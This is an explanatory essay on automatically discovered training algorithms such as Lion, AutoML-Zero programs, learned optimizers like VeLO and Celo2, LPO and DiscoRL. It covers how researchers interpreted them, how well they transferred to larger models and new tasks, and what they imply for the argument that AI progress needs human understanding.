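People who call a training algorithm interpretable may mean that they can follow its arithmetic from the gradient to the change in each weight, that they can explain why this arithmetic trains good models, or that they can predict where the algorithm will fail before they try it. Even with a hand-designed rule, people may be able to follow the arithmetic without being able to explain it or predict its failures. Engineers could read Adam's few lines when it appeared in 2014, but Loshchilov and Hutter did not explain why weight decay worked badly with it until 2017. A discovered rule can be even harder to explain, because no designer had a reason for each line.

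### The bound inside Lion

Lion is short enough to read at once, and all its parts were familiar, but it wasn't clear what problem the combination solved or whether it would reliably settle on a solution. Some months after Lion's publication, a different team answered both questions in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

We can see their main result by rearranging Lion's update:

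$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta_t + \alpha\lambda\left(-\frac{\operatorname{sign}(c_t)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Each new weight is a weighted average of the old weight and either $1/\lambda$ or $-1/\lambda$. An average always lies between the numbers averaged, so a weight that starts between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$ stays there, whatever the gradients are. If a weight starts outside this range, its distance from the range shrinks by at least a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ at every step. When Chen, Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier with $\lambda = 10$, all its weights were within 0.1 of zero after about 200 steps.

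The program found by evolutionary search has a weight-decay constant of 0.46, which keeps every weight within about 2.2 of zero, although no line of the code explicitly sets a limit.

It was harder to prove that Lion finds a low loss within these bounds. Momentum can carry the weights uphill for a while, so the loss itself may rise along the way. The team looked for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises during training, and found one that inside the bounds has the form

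$$H(\theta, m) = L(\theta) + k\sum_i \big(|m_i| + \lambda\,\theta_i m_i\big)$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. No term in the sum can be negative, because $\lambda\theta_i$ lies between $-1$ and 1. $H$ is therefore the loss plus a charge for leftover momentum, and the lowest possible charge is zero. In an idealised Lion with infinitely small steps, $H$ never increases, so the algorithm heads for a minimum of the loss within the bounds. The team also analysed the version with ordinary steps. They say that they found $H$ by working backwards from known inequalities, with some guesswork.

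This means that weight decay in Lion works differently from a penalty on large weights. One of the team's test functions, $(x-1.5)^2 + y^2$, has its minimum at $x = 1.5$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the bound is 2, so Lion can reach the minimum exactly, whereas an ordinary squared penalty of the same strength would move it to 1.2. With $\lambda = 1.5$ the bound is 0.67, and Lion has to stop there. The theory therefore predicts that raising $\lambda$ will start to increase the training loss only when the bounds exclude the best weights. On a network trained to classify small photographs, the loss started to rise at about $\lambda = 0.56$.

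Chen, Liu and colleagues also have an explanation for Lion's two separate momentum constants. With the default values, Lion gives the current gradient about eleven times as much weight as the previous one when it chooses a direction. An ordinary running average would weight the two almost equally. This extra weight turns ordinary momentum into Nesterov momentum, a classical method for speeding up gradient descent. None of this explains why Lion's image classifiers did better than AdamW's on new images, which was the main reason for interest in Lion.

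The theory covers a family of optimizers, called Lion-$\mathcal K$, in which other functions replace the sign. One member is Muon, which people had designed separately. Lion turns every entry of the momentum into plus or minus one, while Muon sets all the singular values of the momentum matrix, the factors by which it stretches different directions, to one. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) used the Lion theory to show that Muon with weight decay limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, so explaining a rule found by random edits also helped people understand one they had designed themselves. *Lions and Muons* interprets both optimizers as versions of the Frank–Wolfe method, a classical way to solve problems with constraints. In that method, each step moves part of the way towards the point of the allowed region that lies furthest in the downhill direction,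 as in the rearranged update above.

### Evolved code as biology

The programs that Real and colleagues evolved with AutoML-Zero were harder to read. The researchers could print every line, but many lines had no effect on the predictions, and variable names such as `s7` didn't describe what the variables did. Automatic analysis removed the useless lines. To find out which of the remaining lines mattered, the researchers borrowed methods from molecular biology.

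The researchers first looked for motifs, pieces of code that recurred in independent searches. They treated recurrence as evidence that a motif was useful, just as a feature that evolves separately in unrelated animals probably helps them. They then tested a motif by deleting it from the program (knock-out) or adding it to a simpler one (knock-in). After each knock-out from the best program, they retuned all the constants, since otherwise accuracy might have fallen only because the old constants no longer suited the shortened program.

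Four of the six pieces tested this way were useful. Removing the sum of past weights had by far the largest effect. Removing the products of pairs of pixels lowered accuracy by 1.46 percentage points, removing the rescaling of gradients by 1.20, and removing the noise by only 0.16.

These methods can establish that a piece of code helps without explaining why. The clearest case is the learning rate computed from the average weight, the motif that appeared in 24 of 30 searches with ten classes. In the program that the paper prints, it consists of these lines, shown here without the code between them and with comments added:

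```
s1 = mean(m1)     # average weight in one layer
s1 = abs(s1)
s1 = sin(s1)
v8 = s1 * v8      # error times learning rate
```

Every operation is familiar from school, so people could read this rule completely, but Real and colleagues couldn't explain why it worked.

Reading the programs did help when some failed on larger images. Some evolved programs set the learning rate with a line such as `s2 = norm(v1)`, because that vector's length happened to be a good learning rate on the small proxy tasks. But a vector's length depends on how many entries it has. If the entries stay about the same size, going from 16 inputs to 3,072 makes the vector about 14 times as long, and the learning rate rises with it. The researchers replaced such lines with tunable constants, which restored the programs' performance. The failure is easy to predict once we know what the line does, but the researchers needed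 a time-consuming manual analysis to find such lines.

### Momentum inside a learned optimizer

Researchers can't study a learned optimizer by deleting lines of code, but they can run it on inputs of their choice. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained small recurrent networks as optimizers for four tasks, from linear regression to a digit-recognition network with 82,250 weights. The optimizers received only the gradient as input. They were trained to minimize the average loss over a run, and on that measure they beat momentum, Adam and a third hand-designed optimizer, all carefully tuned.

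To see what a network was doing, the researchers held its memory fixed, fed it a range of gradients and plotted the resulting change in the parameter. Hand-designed rules have recognisable shapes on such a plot:

- Gradient descent gives a straight line, and its slope is the learning rate.
- Momentum moves the line up or down, depending on past gradients.
- Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, makes the line flat at both ends.
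- Optimizers that adapt the step size, such as Adam, change the slope.

The learned optimizers' curves were flat at the ends, so the networks had learned a soft form of clipping. The curves also moved up and down as the memory changed, which suggested momentum.

The team confirmed the momentum by studying how the memory changes from step to step. When the gradient is zero, the memory settles at a fixed point, a state that the next step leaves unchanged. Close to this point, a complicated network behaves almost like a linear one, and its memory splits into separate parts that each follow

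$$v_{\text{new}} = \beta v + \alpha g + \text{constant}$$

Apart from the constant, this is the momentum rule, and the researchers could calculate $\beta$ from the network's weights. In the optimizer for one of the tasks, a single such part accounted for nearly all of the optimizer's behavior. Some of the learned optimizers had exactly the $\beta$ that was best for ordinary momentum, and these performed no better than ordinary momentum. The others gained from clipping, learning-rate schedules and several ways of adapting the learning rate, some of which Maheswaranathan and colleagues considered new.

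People could understand these networks after some work, and much of what the networks contained was already in textbooks. But these networks were unusually easy to study, because each handled one parameter at a time and received one number per step. VeLO takes in much more information, so a single curve can't show how it behaves.

### From a network to a formula

Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), the network that replaces PPO's penalty on large policy changes, was easier to analyse because its designers deliberately limited its inputs. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), Lu, Kuba and colleagues built all the inputs from the probability ratio $r$ and the advantage $A$, and they note that more inputs would have made the rule harder to analyse.

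The researchers also had part of the explanation before the search began. An existing theory guarantees that learning converges, at least in an idealised setting, if the penalty is never negative and has zero value and zero slope where the policy hasn't changed. They built the network so that any weights would meet these conditions exactly or very nearly. The search therefore looked for a better rule only among those the theory covered.

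With two inputs, the whole rule fits on a heat map that shows where it pushes an action's probability up and where it pushes it down. Lu and colleagues noticed two features that recurred in rules from different searches:

- **Rollback.** When an action looks bad, LPO lowers its probability only so far. If the probability falls further, the rule pushes it back up, so the agent keeps trying the action occasionally.
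- **Cautious optimism.** When an action looks good, LPO raises its probability more and more slowly, and it largely ignores extreme advantages, which may be errors in the value estimates.

Both features keep the policy from settling on a few actions too early. In tests on the simulated robot Ant, LPO's agents kept their behaviour more varied than PPO's throughout training.

The researchers then wrote a formula with these two features and called it Discovered Policy Optimisation. Its penalty is

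$$f = \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\ (r-1)A - 2\tanh\big((r-1)A/2\big)\big) & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\ \max\big(0,\ A\log r - 0.6\tanh\big(A\log r/0.6\big)\big) & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

When a good action is already 1.5 times as likely as before, PPO gives no incentive to raise its probability further. The formula keeps 94% of the incentive if the advantage is 1, but under 3% if it is 10. For a bad action with an advantage of $-1$, the formula lowers the probability to about 56% of its old value and pushes it back up if it falls below that.

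On the simulated robots, the formula matched LPO and beat PPO in most environments, although the search had used only Ant. This is good evidence that the researchers had identified the features that mattered. The heat map also had sharp spikes near $r = 1$. Lu and colleagues judged that these were mostly artifacts of the network, because adding them to the formula didn't improve the results.

The fitting can also be automated. In *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits data, to imitate learned optimizers. They wanted to see what the networks had learned and to avoid the extra memory that the networks need. They also used their findings to design a lighter optimizer that they could train on larger problems. But a fitted formula explains a network only to the extent that it behaves like the network.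 When Goldie and colleagues fitted a formula to OPEN, the result was easy to read, but it was nearly constant and couldn't train an agent.

### What DiscoRL's agents predict

DiscoRL is much harder to analyse because its meta-network has a long memory and the agents' predictions $y$ and $z$ have no preset meaning. Oh and colleagues report on the project's website that these predictions contain information about events moderately far in the future, such as large rewards and changes in the policy's entropy (how random the agent's choices are). In the *Nature* paper, they tested this by training separate networks to forecast such events from an agent's outputs. Networks given the discovered predictions forecast these events better than networks given the policy or the value function. In the shooting game Beam Rider, the predictions responded most to distant enemies, whereas the policy responded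 most to nearby ones.

To find out how the meta-network uses the information in these predictions, the researchers altered an agent's predictions at later moments and found that the targets for earlier moments changed. The rule was therefore bootstrapping from later predictions, as hand-designed algorithms do with value functions. Its predecessor, LPG, had also discovered a form of bootstrapping. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, agents did worse when the meta-network could no longer use the predictions, so at least some of the benefit of $y$ and $z$ comes from better targets, not only from better features in the agent's network.

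That analysis concerned Disco57. Luo studied the memory of the later Disco103 with a kind of transplant. A donor agent trained for 400 updates on the paddle game Catch, with rewards either a thousand times larger than normal or a thousand times smaller. Luo then copied the rule's memory from the donor's training into that of a new agent with very small rewards. In one version the memory could change from then on, and in the other Luo restored the donor's memory after every update. A score of 1 is perfect play, and 0 is random play:

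| Donor's rewards | Memory free to change | Memory held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Equally small | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| A million times larger | 0.53 | 0.02 |

A fixed memory is enough if it comes from an agent with similar rewards, but the wrong memory almost prevents learning. This suggests that the memory holds information about the size of the rewards, but doesn't show how the meta-network uses that information in its calculations.

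Luo also traced an apparent advantage of Disco103 to replay storage rather than its weights. Disco103 seemed to adapt much better than DQN when the controls in Catch were suddenly reversed, but the two algorithms stored different amounts of past experience for replay. With equal storage, DQN adapted slightly better.

### Programs compared with networks

| Discovery | Can people read it? | Can they explain why it works? | Can they predict failures? |
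|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Yes | Partly | Some, such as too much weight decay |
| AutoML-Zero's ten-class learning rate | Yes | No | Not shown |
| Small learned optimizers | After analysis | Largely, from known methods | Not shown |
| LPO | Yes, as a heat map | Partly | Not shown |
| DiscoRL | No | Partly | Mostly by testing |

The common claim that programs are interpretable and networks aren't is closest to true in the first column. Even there, interpretability depends on size as well as form. LPO has only two underlying inputs and no memory, so seeing everything it does from its heat map is easier than following a raw AutoML-Zero program of several dozen lines.

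Whether a rule is a program or a network is a poor guide to whether people can explain it. DiscoPOP's loss fits on one line, but it still isn't clear why it should rise before it falls. LPO is a network, and analysing it gave people a new formula and two ideas they can use elsewhere. Programs do have one important advantage, since people can prove things about them. The bound on Lion's weights holds for every model and every set of gradients, whereas the probes of DiscoRL describe agents in the games the researchers examined. LPO shows that people can prove things about a network too, but only if its designers restrict what the search can find.

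Failures are hard to predict for both kinds of rule, and with DiscoRL, predicting them has mostly meant running more experiments. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used more than 1,800 training and evaluation runs to test how Disco103 and other algorithms behave beside a partner that is also learning. In a task where simulated robots shelter one another from the wind, Disco103 did well when the partner learned from their shared experience but badly when the partner learned separately, and in the second case it did worse as the sheltering effect grew stronger. Luo and Li attribute this partly to the rule not accounting for how its own updates will change what the partner learns. People could have suspected this weakness without examining the rule's weights, because the search had trained each agent alone in its own environment.

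## Do the discoveries work outside the setting where they were found?

Since failures are hard to predict, people mostly find them by using a rule somewhere new. They may train a larger model, use different data or environments, or compare someone else's rule with carefully tuned competitors. A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, VeLO did well on kinds of tasks that its search never included, but it struggled with language models much larger than those in its training.

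### Lion against a well-tuned AdamW

Lion's developers reported that it trained one language model to AdamW's final performance in half the steps. Any such figure depends on how well AdamW was tuned. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues took a recipe that many optimizer papers had copied from GPT-3 and changed only the learning rate. This made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore look twice as fast as AdamW just because its developers had tuned it but not AdamW.

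Wen and colleagues tuned 11 optimizers separately, including AdamW and Lion, on language models of 130, 300 and 520 million parameters. They changed one setting at a time, kept the change if the validation loss fell by more than 0.003, and stopped when no single change helped. They also varied the amount of training text from about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, a rule of thumb called the Chinchilla ratio, to eight times that.

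To turn losses into speeds, they fitted a curve for how AdamW's loss falls as the number of training tokens $D$ grows:

$$\hat L(D) = a D^{-b} + c$$

The curve shows how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. If the other optimizer used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

By this measure, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW, but the gap widened as the models grew. Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so using the same value for both would have made the comparison unfair.

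Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* and found that Lion's ranking depended on the setting. On a model of 124 million parameters, Lion improved greatly with larger batches, as its developers had found with images, and was at least as good as AdamW with 262,000 tokens per batch. It also beat AdamW when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start of training. But on a model of 720 million parameters, Lion did worse than AdamW even with batches of a million tokens.

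In both benchmarks, therefore, Lion did relatively worse on larger models. Neither benchmark isolates the cause, but Lion's fixed step length may contribute. Semenov and colleagues had to halve Lion's learning rate when they went from 124 to 210 million parameters, whereas AdamW's best settings stayed the same. Having to retune Lion is a drawback for anyone planning a single very large run, because they can't try several learning rates at full size.

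Lion did transfer in the sense that a program selected on tiny models trains much larger ones almost as well as AdamW, but its large speed-up did not carry over. Lion still saves memory, about 4 gigabytes for a billion-parameter model according to figures in *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimizers for language models. The saving matters less on large clusters, which often already divide the optimizer's memory among many chips.

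### Muon, a rule that people designed

Muon is a useful comparison because people derived it from reasoning about weight matrices instead of finding it by automated search. It did better than Lion in the same benchmark, but its advantage also shrank with size:

| Model size | Lion compared with tuned AdamW | Muon compared with tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 130 to 520 million parameters | At most 5% slower | About 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast |
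| 1.2 billion | Not tested | About 1.1 times as fast |
| 7 billion, predicted from smaller models | Not predicted | Slightly higher loss |

A rule can lose its advantage on larger models even when no automated search has overfitted it to small ones. People also test their own ideas on small models. Muon, for example, became known partly through speed-runs, which are contests to train a small model such as NanoGPT as fast as possible.

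Wen and colleagues also found that the fastest optimizers all multiplied gradients by matrices, as Muon does. Optimizers that treated each parameter separately, including Lion, were close to AdamW in speed once all were well tuned. The language in which Chen and colleagues searched for Lion made it easier to express rules that resembled familiar optimizers. Lion's modest results may therefore be due more to that language than to its discovery by a machine.

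Muon has also made more progress in large-scale language-model training. Wen and colleagues write that developers had not widely adopted any of the new optimizers. They name one notable exception, Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot trained with a variant of Muon. Google has also used Lion in its system for predicting ad clicks. In his 2026 survey, Ranganath still calls AdamW the dominant optimizer for large language models.

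Moonshot's choice of Muon for Kimi K2 seems to conflict with the prediction that Muon's advantage would be gone by 7 billion parameters, since Kimi K2 is far larger than that. But a company's choice of optimizer isn't a controlled comparison, and the prediction extrapolates well beyond the models used to fit it. Muon had also changed since its original version, which applied no weight decay to the main weight matrices. Semenov and colleagues found that the original version got worse as models grew. A version with weight decay on all parameters did consistently well.

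The answer also depends on whether the comparison holds data or training time equal. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (October 2026) trained two language models and two vision Transformers with both Muon and AdamW. With equal amounts of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. With equal training time, it did better on images but worse on language, because its calculations took up more than half of the time. Better code would narrow that gap, since Wen and colleagues cite work that brought the extra computation below 10%. Muon was also more sensitive to tuning. Picking one of the tested settings at random worsened its validation results by 13.66% on average, compared with 7.52% for AdamW.

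Muon's benefits may carry over into later stages of training. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), a model with 1.2 billion parameters scored 33.8% on school mathematics problems when both pre-trained and fine-tuned with Muon, compared with 27.8% when AdamW was used for both stages. At the same model size and ratio of data to parameters, Wen and colleagues found almost no difference in average benchmark scores, with 66.98 for Muon and 67.15 for AdamW. They tested their models before fine-tuning and on different benchmarks, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Fine-tuning with Muon also gave higher average scores in five of six settings on public models of up to 14 billion parameters that other companies had pre-trained.

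### A learning rate that fitted only the small tasks

AutoML-Zero is the clearest example of how a rule can fail on larger tasks. Lines such as `s2 = norm(v1)` caused the problem because they used an expression in place of a setting that should change from task to task. Real and colleagues call this hyperparameter coupling, and they had to replace these lines by hand.

The evaluator can't detect the problem on the small tasks alone. Suppose the best learning rate there is 0.05. One program sets `s2 = 0.05`, while another sets `s2 = norm(v1)`, where the vector `v1` happens to have length 0.05. Both get the same score, so the search is as likely to keep one as the other.

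To see what happens on a larger task, take a linear model that learns from one example at a time. Let $x$ be the features, $e$ the error and $a$ the learning rate. Gradient descent on half the squared error adds $a e x$ to the weights, and the error on the same example becomes

$$e_{\text{new}} = \left(1 - a\,\|x\|^2\right) e$$

If each feature has a typical size of 1, $\|x\|^2$ is about equal to the number of features. Real and colleagues' small tasks often had 16 features, and the full-size images had 3,072. If each entry of `v1` stays at 0.0125, one update multiplies the error by the following amounts:

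| How the program sets the learning rate | 16 features | 3,072 features |
|---|---|---|
| `norm(v1)` | 0.2 | About $-2{,}100$ |
| The constant 0.05 | 0.2 | About $-150$ |
| The constant after retuning, 0.0003 | Not needed | 0.08 |

The larger task needs a learning rate 192 times smaller, but the expression makes it about 14 times larger. The paper's other example, the dot product of a vector with itself, would make it 192 times larger.

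The constant also fails at first, but it is easy to repair. Real and colleagues retuned each program by multiplying its constants by random factors between 0.001 and 1,000, which can turn 0.05 into 0.0003. The expression `norm(v1)` has no constant, so this tuning can't fix it unless someone first replaces it with one.

Testing each program on several input sizes would have exposed many of these expressions. In the main search, each process used only one input size, which was 8, 16 or 256 features. Programs moved between processes, which created some pressure to work at other sizes, but no single score directly penalised a learning rate that worked at only one size.

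### Where VeLO held up and where it failed

VeLO also chooses its own step sizes, but its choices depend on network weights, so nobody can find the faulty line and replace it with a constant. Metz and colleagues tested it on many tasks unlike those in its training:

| What was new | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Finding objects in images | Lower training loss than the usual optimizer |
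| Kind of task | Training an image network to imitate a larger one | Better than the published baseline |
| Kind of task | Predicting properties of materials | Better after 46,000 steps than tuned Adam after 184,000 |
| Size | Vision Transformers | Close to heavily tuned Adam, except at 650 million parameters |
| Size | A language model with 8 billion parameters | Unstable, and worse than an untuned baseline |
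| Length | The materials task for 200,000 steps or more | Worse than the baseline |
| Source of the gradients | Teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk | Worse than Adam |

VeLO's training explains much of this pattern. It covered thousands of varied tasks and many kinds of network, but included few large models or very long runs. Only a few models had even 25 million parameters, and most runs lasted at most 20,000 steps, though some later ones lasted up to 200,000. None of the tasks involved reinforcement learning.

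Every training run also began with random weights. When VeLO took over a model that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss immediately jumped. This limits its use, because developers often fine-tune existing models instead of training new ones.

On a language model of 100 million parameters, many VeLO runs diverged because the network's internal signals grew too large for the computer to represent accurately. Metz and colleagues stabilized training by adding a very small amount of weight decay. VeLO then beat a tuned baseline with small batches but not with large ones. The weight decay also gave users a setting to tune, even though VeLO was supposed to make tuning unnecessary.

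VeLO's developers had reported that it was at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate on half of their test tasks. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, an independent evaluation, tested VeLO on a public set of benchmarks and found that it did not reduce the training loss faster than competing optimizers. Lion's advantage was also much harder to reproduce in independent comparisons.

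### Taking the step size out of the network

Later learned optimizers took far less compute to train. *Celo* (2025) trained its optimizer in 24 GPU-hours and tested it on 17 tasks outside the training set, including language modelling. But the optimizer still learned its own learning-rate schedule, which Moudgil and colleagues say kept it from working on large tasks.

Their next version, Celo2, leaves the learning rate and its schedule to the user. It also rescales the network's output. If the network proposes a set of changes $\Delta$ for one block of parameters, the basic version applies

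$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(\Delta^2)}}$$

apart from weight decay. If a block has two parameters and the network proposes 0.003 and $-0.004$, the rescaled values are 0.85 and $-1.13$. If it proposes 0.3 and $-0.4$, they are the same. The network can therefore decide how the parameters should move relative to one another, but the user decides how far they move overall. This is much the same repair that Real and colleagues made by hand, except that here the researchers built it in before the search began.

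The search that produced Celo2 used only four tasks, each using a small network to classify 8-by-8-pixel images. It took 4.5 GPU-hours, compared with 4,000 TPU-months for VeLO. Celo2 still trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than those in the search. It remained stable and did better than both VeLO and a tuned AdamW. On ImageNet, it ran for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as any run in the search, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It also matched a tuned AdamW on Atari games, where VeLO got stuck at much lower scores.

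Some of this success comes from rules that people designed. The full Celo2 applies Muon's matrix operation to the network's output and uses Adam for some parameters. A simpler version without either addition still trained a smaller language model stably, but both additions improved it. The comparison with VeLO isn't quite even, because Moudgil and colleagues generally tried seven learning rates for the other optimizers, while VeLO set its own.

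Huang and colleagues then improved Celo2 by training it more on the later stages of training runs. Their version did substantially better than the original on a model of 1.3 billion parameters. Learned optimizers can now work at this size, but Muon, which people designed, still had the lowest loss in this test.

### DiscoRL beyond Atari

In reinforcement learning, a new environment can change the observations, the possible actions and the rewards all at once. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) discovered Disco57 on 57 Atari games and tested it, without further changes to the rule, on benchmarks that the search had not used:

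- ProcGen is a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, so an agent can't simply memorise them. According to the *Nature* paper, Disco57 outperformed the published methods, including PPO and MuZero, an algorithm that learns to predict the game and plan ahead.
- NetHack is a long and difficult dungeon game. Disco57's agent would have placed third in a 2021 contest with more than 40 teams, without the game-specific knowledge that the top entries used.
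- Crafter is a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. Disco57 was competitive there but not the best.

The researchers ran another search that added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, for a total of 103 environments. The result, Disco103, did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. Its ProcGen results no longer count as transfer because the search used those games, but neither search used Crafter, NetHack or Sokoban. Disco103 reached human-level scores on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

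Having more environments probably helped Disco103, but its search also used nearly twice as much compute, and the new environments were of different kinds. In another experiment in the *Nature* paper, the researchers ran the same procedure on 57 simple grid-worlds, and the resulting rule did much worse on Atari than Disco57. Both searches used 57 environments, so the number can't explain the difference. The grid-worlds probably lacked challenges that a rule needs to handle in richer games. Disco57 was also tested on the same Atari games used to discover it, so some of the gap may be ordinary fit to those games.

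Oh and colleagues also report that the rule works for agents with many more parameters and much more experience than those in the search. The rule is this flexible partly because the meta-network does not receive the screen image. However, Luo and Li found that Disco103 performed poorly when it had to learn beside a partner that was learning separately.

### Recipes that language models found

LLM-found recipes have been tested on new questions or data more often than they have been applied unchanged to much larger models, and even these tests have given mixed results. The best-scoring loss in the DiscoPOP search did worse than the standard method on new questions, while the Claude agents' methods for reducing deception and other failures still worked on hidden benchmarks. But each hidden benchmark measured the same failure the agents had worked on, so the test was fairly close to the original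 setting.

Critics say that automated research mostly overfits to one setup. Pelleriti and colleagues found overfitting on programming contests, which gives this some support. Li and colleagues ran a new search for every reinforcement-learning task. That makes sense when a search needs only a few GPU-days, but a good score then shows how well a recipe fits one task, not whether it can be reused on others.

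Speed-run recipes, whether written by people or language models, are especially likely to overfit, because contestants tune everything for one model, one dataset and one target. Bai and colleagues' experiments with OPAL offer indirect evidence. When they changed the batch size or the language, adjusting a contest recipe during training worked at least as well as any of the fixed recipes. Some of the tuning in those recipes was probably specific to the original contest.

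Muon's history shows that a speed-run can also produce something of lasting use. A contest recipe combines many choices, and some may transfer while others don't. To find out which, researchers would have to test each choice separately on a larger model, against a baseline tuned just as carefully.

### Form or breadth?

Whether a rule is symbolic or a neural network is a poor guide to whether it will transfer. Lion and the AutoML-Zero programs are all symbolic, but Lion worked on far larger models with ordinary tuning, while some of the AutoML-Zero programs failed until people rewrote them. VeLO and Celo2 are both networks, but Celo2 worked much better on large models. In Goldie and colleagues' comparison, formulas fitted to networks did no better in new environments than the networks did.

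A discovery is more likely to work elsewhere if the search used a variety of tasks. In AutoML-Zero, a search with one artificial task produced a program with the answer written into it, while a search with 100 tasks produced one that could learn. AutoML-Zero also varied the images used in the search and tested the resulting programs on new photograph tasks. When the search used only photographs, 13% of 30 searches produced a program that beat a plain neural network, compared with 27% for a mixture of photographs and handwritten digits and none for digits alone. The difference between 13% and 27% is only four searches and could be chance, but the failure of the digits-only searches suggests that training tasks have to resemble the eventual use in relevant ways.

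Celo2 is the main evidence that the variety of tasks used in the search doesn't fully explain how well a rule transfers. Its four tiny tasks were far less varied than VeLO's thousands, yet it transferred better to large models. Celo2 leaves the step size for people to tune, and the step size is one of the settings most likely to go wrong when the size of a model changes. A search can therefore prepare a rule for a change either by including that change among its tasks or by leaving the affected setting for people to tune.

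Whether a rule is a program or a neural network matters mainly when people need to fix it. In a program, they could find `norm(v1)` and replace it with a constant. With VeLO, they could add weight decay outside the network, but they had to design and train a new optimizer to take the step size out of the network.

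## Do these results show that AI can improve itself without understanding?

People could repair the AutoML-Zero programs, and take the step size out of VeLO's successor, only after working out what had gone wrong. The searches had found the rules without any such diagnosis, by keeping whatever scored well. If a score is enough to keep improving AI, progress doesn't depend on anyone understanding it. That would contradict a well-known 2011 argument that understanding limits how fast AI can advance.

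### The complexity brake and the reply to it

The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted a "singularity" by 2045, meaning a point after which ever smarter machines outrun all human capabilities. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves thought this far too soon. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A singularity needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
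2. People can't create that software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.
3. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become.
4. Understanding therefore advances more and more slowly, and so does the software that depends on it.

Allen and Greaves call the difficulty in step 3 the complexity brake. They point to neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research, where breakthroughs come irregularly and sometimes overturn what scientists thought they had settled.

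The conclusion needs both step 2 and step 3. We can agree that the brain gets harder to explain the more we learn about it, and still doubt that anyone has to explain it to build something as capable. The writer Lincoln Cannon made this reply the same month in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), where he argued that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. That is a way of copying a brain. AI Impacts' summary of the original argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, lists copying as one of three routes to the software, along with understanding the brain and building something equivalent from scratch.

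Searches for training algorithms belong to the last of these routes, and they suggest a more general reply than Cannon's. An outer loop needs candidates and a way to score them, but no explanation of why one candidate beat another. Biological evolution produced the brain this way, without any theory of cognition.

Lion is a modern example on a much smaller scale. The search found the program, and a different team worked out months later what problem it solves. Real and colleagues used the learning rate computed from the average weight without finding out why it helped. So if step 2 means that every improvement needs an explanation first, it is false for training algorithms. But Allen and Greaves were writing about human-level intelligence, and a few better update rules don't show that search alone could produce it.

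### What people gave each search

The reply also makes the searches sound more independent than they were. People supplied a lot of understanding before each search began, and often added more after it ended.

| Search | What people built in | Starting point | Source of the score | Human work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | 65 operations and the split into `Setup`, `Predict` and `Learn` | Empty programs | Small image tasks | Decoding the code and replacing faulty learning rates |
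| Lion | The gradient, 45 functions and two memory variables | AdamW | Proxy tasks, then a funnel of larger ones | Choosing one program and simplifying it |
| DiscoRL | The agent's outputs, a value function, the form of the targets and the outer algorithm | Random network weights | Returns in games | Probing the predictions |
| AlphaEvolve | A problem statement, and language models trained on human text and code | A program that runs | The user's evaluator | Checking and interpreting the results |

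For Lion, AdamW is probably the most valuable item in the table. It builds on decades of work on momentum and step sizes, and none of more than two million random programs came close to its performance. DiscoRL started from random weights, but its designers had built in a policy, a value function, and the assumption that learning consists of moving outputs towards targets. Without the value function, the search found a weaker rule.

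None of this refutes the reply. People designed AdamW once, and the search then improved on it without further explanation. The complexity brake is about successive improvements, so we need to know whether people can supply their understanding once or have to keep adding more.

So far, people have had to keep adding understanding by working out what an earlier search couldn't do and then building a new one. Chen and colleagues judged the components in the search by Bello and colleagues too restrictive, so they wrote a more flexible language before searching for Lion. DiscoRL's designers gave agents more to predict than LPG had, and restored the value function that LPG had left out. Celo2's designers took the step size out of the network because VeLO had handled it badly on large models.

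AlphaEvolve's users have had a similar experience in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. Before that study, in-house experts had learned that AlphaEvolve did better on the kissing number problem when they asked for a program that searches for an arrangement of spheres within a time limit than when they asked for the arrangement itself. The team then wrote this reformulation into the instructions of an assistant that helps new users.

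But repeated human help doesn't establish the brake that Allen and Greaves described, in which understanding gets harder to obtain. Nobody has measured whether each redesign of these searches took more insight than the one before. Celo2's redesign was a fairly simple idea, and its search took a few GPU-hours, compared with thousands of TPU-months for VeLO's.

### Testing in place of understanding

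A search that lacks the understanding to predict which change will help has to try many changes, which takes more computing time. This extra time grows with the size of the models.

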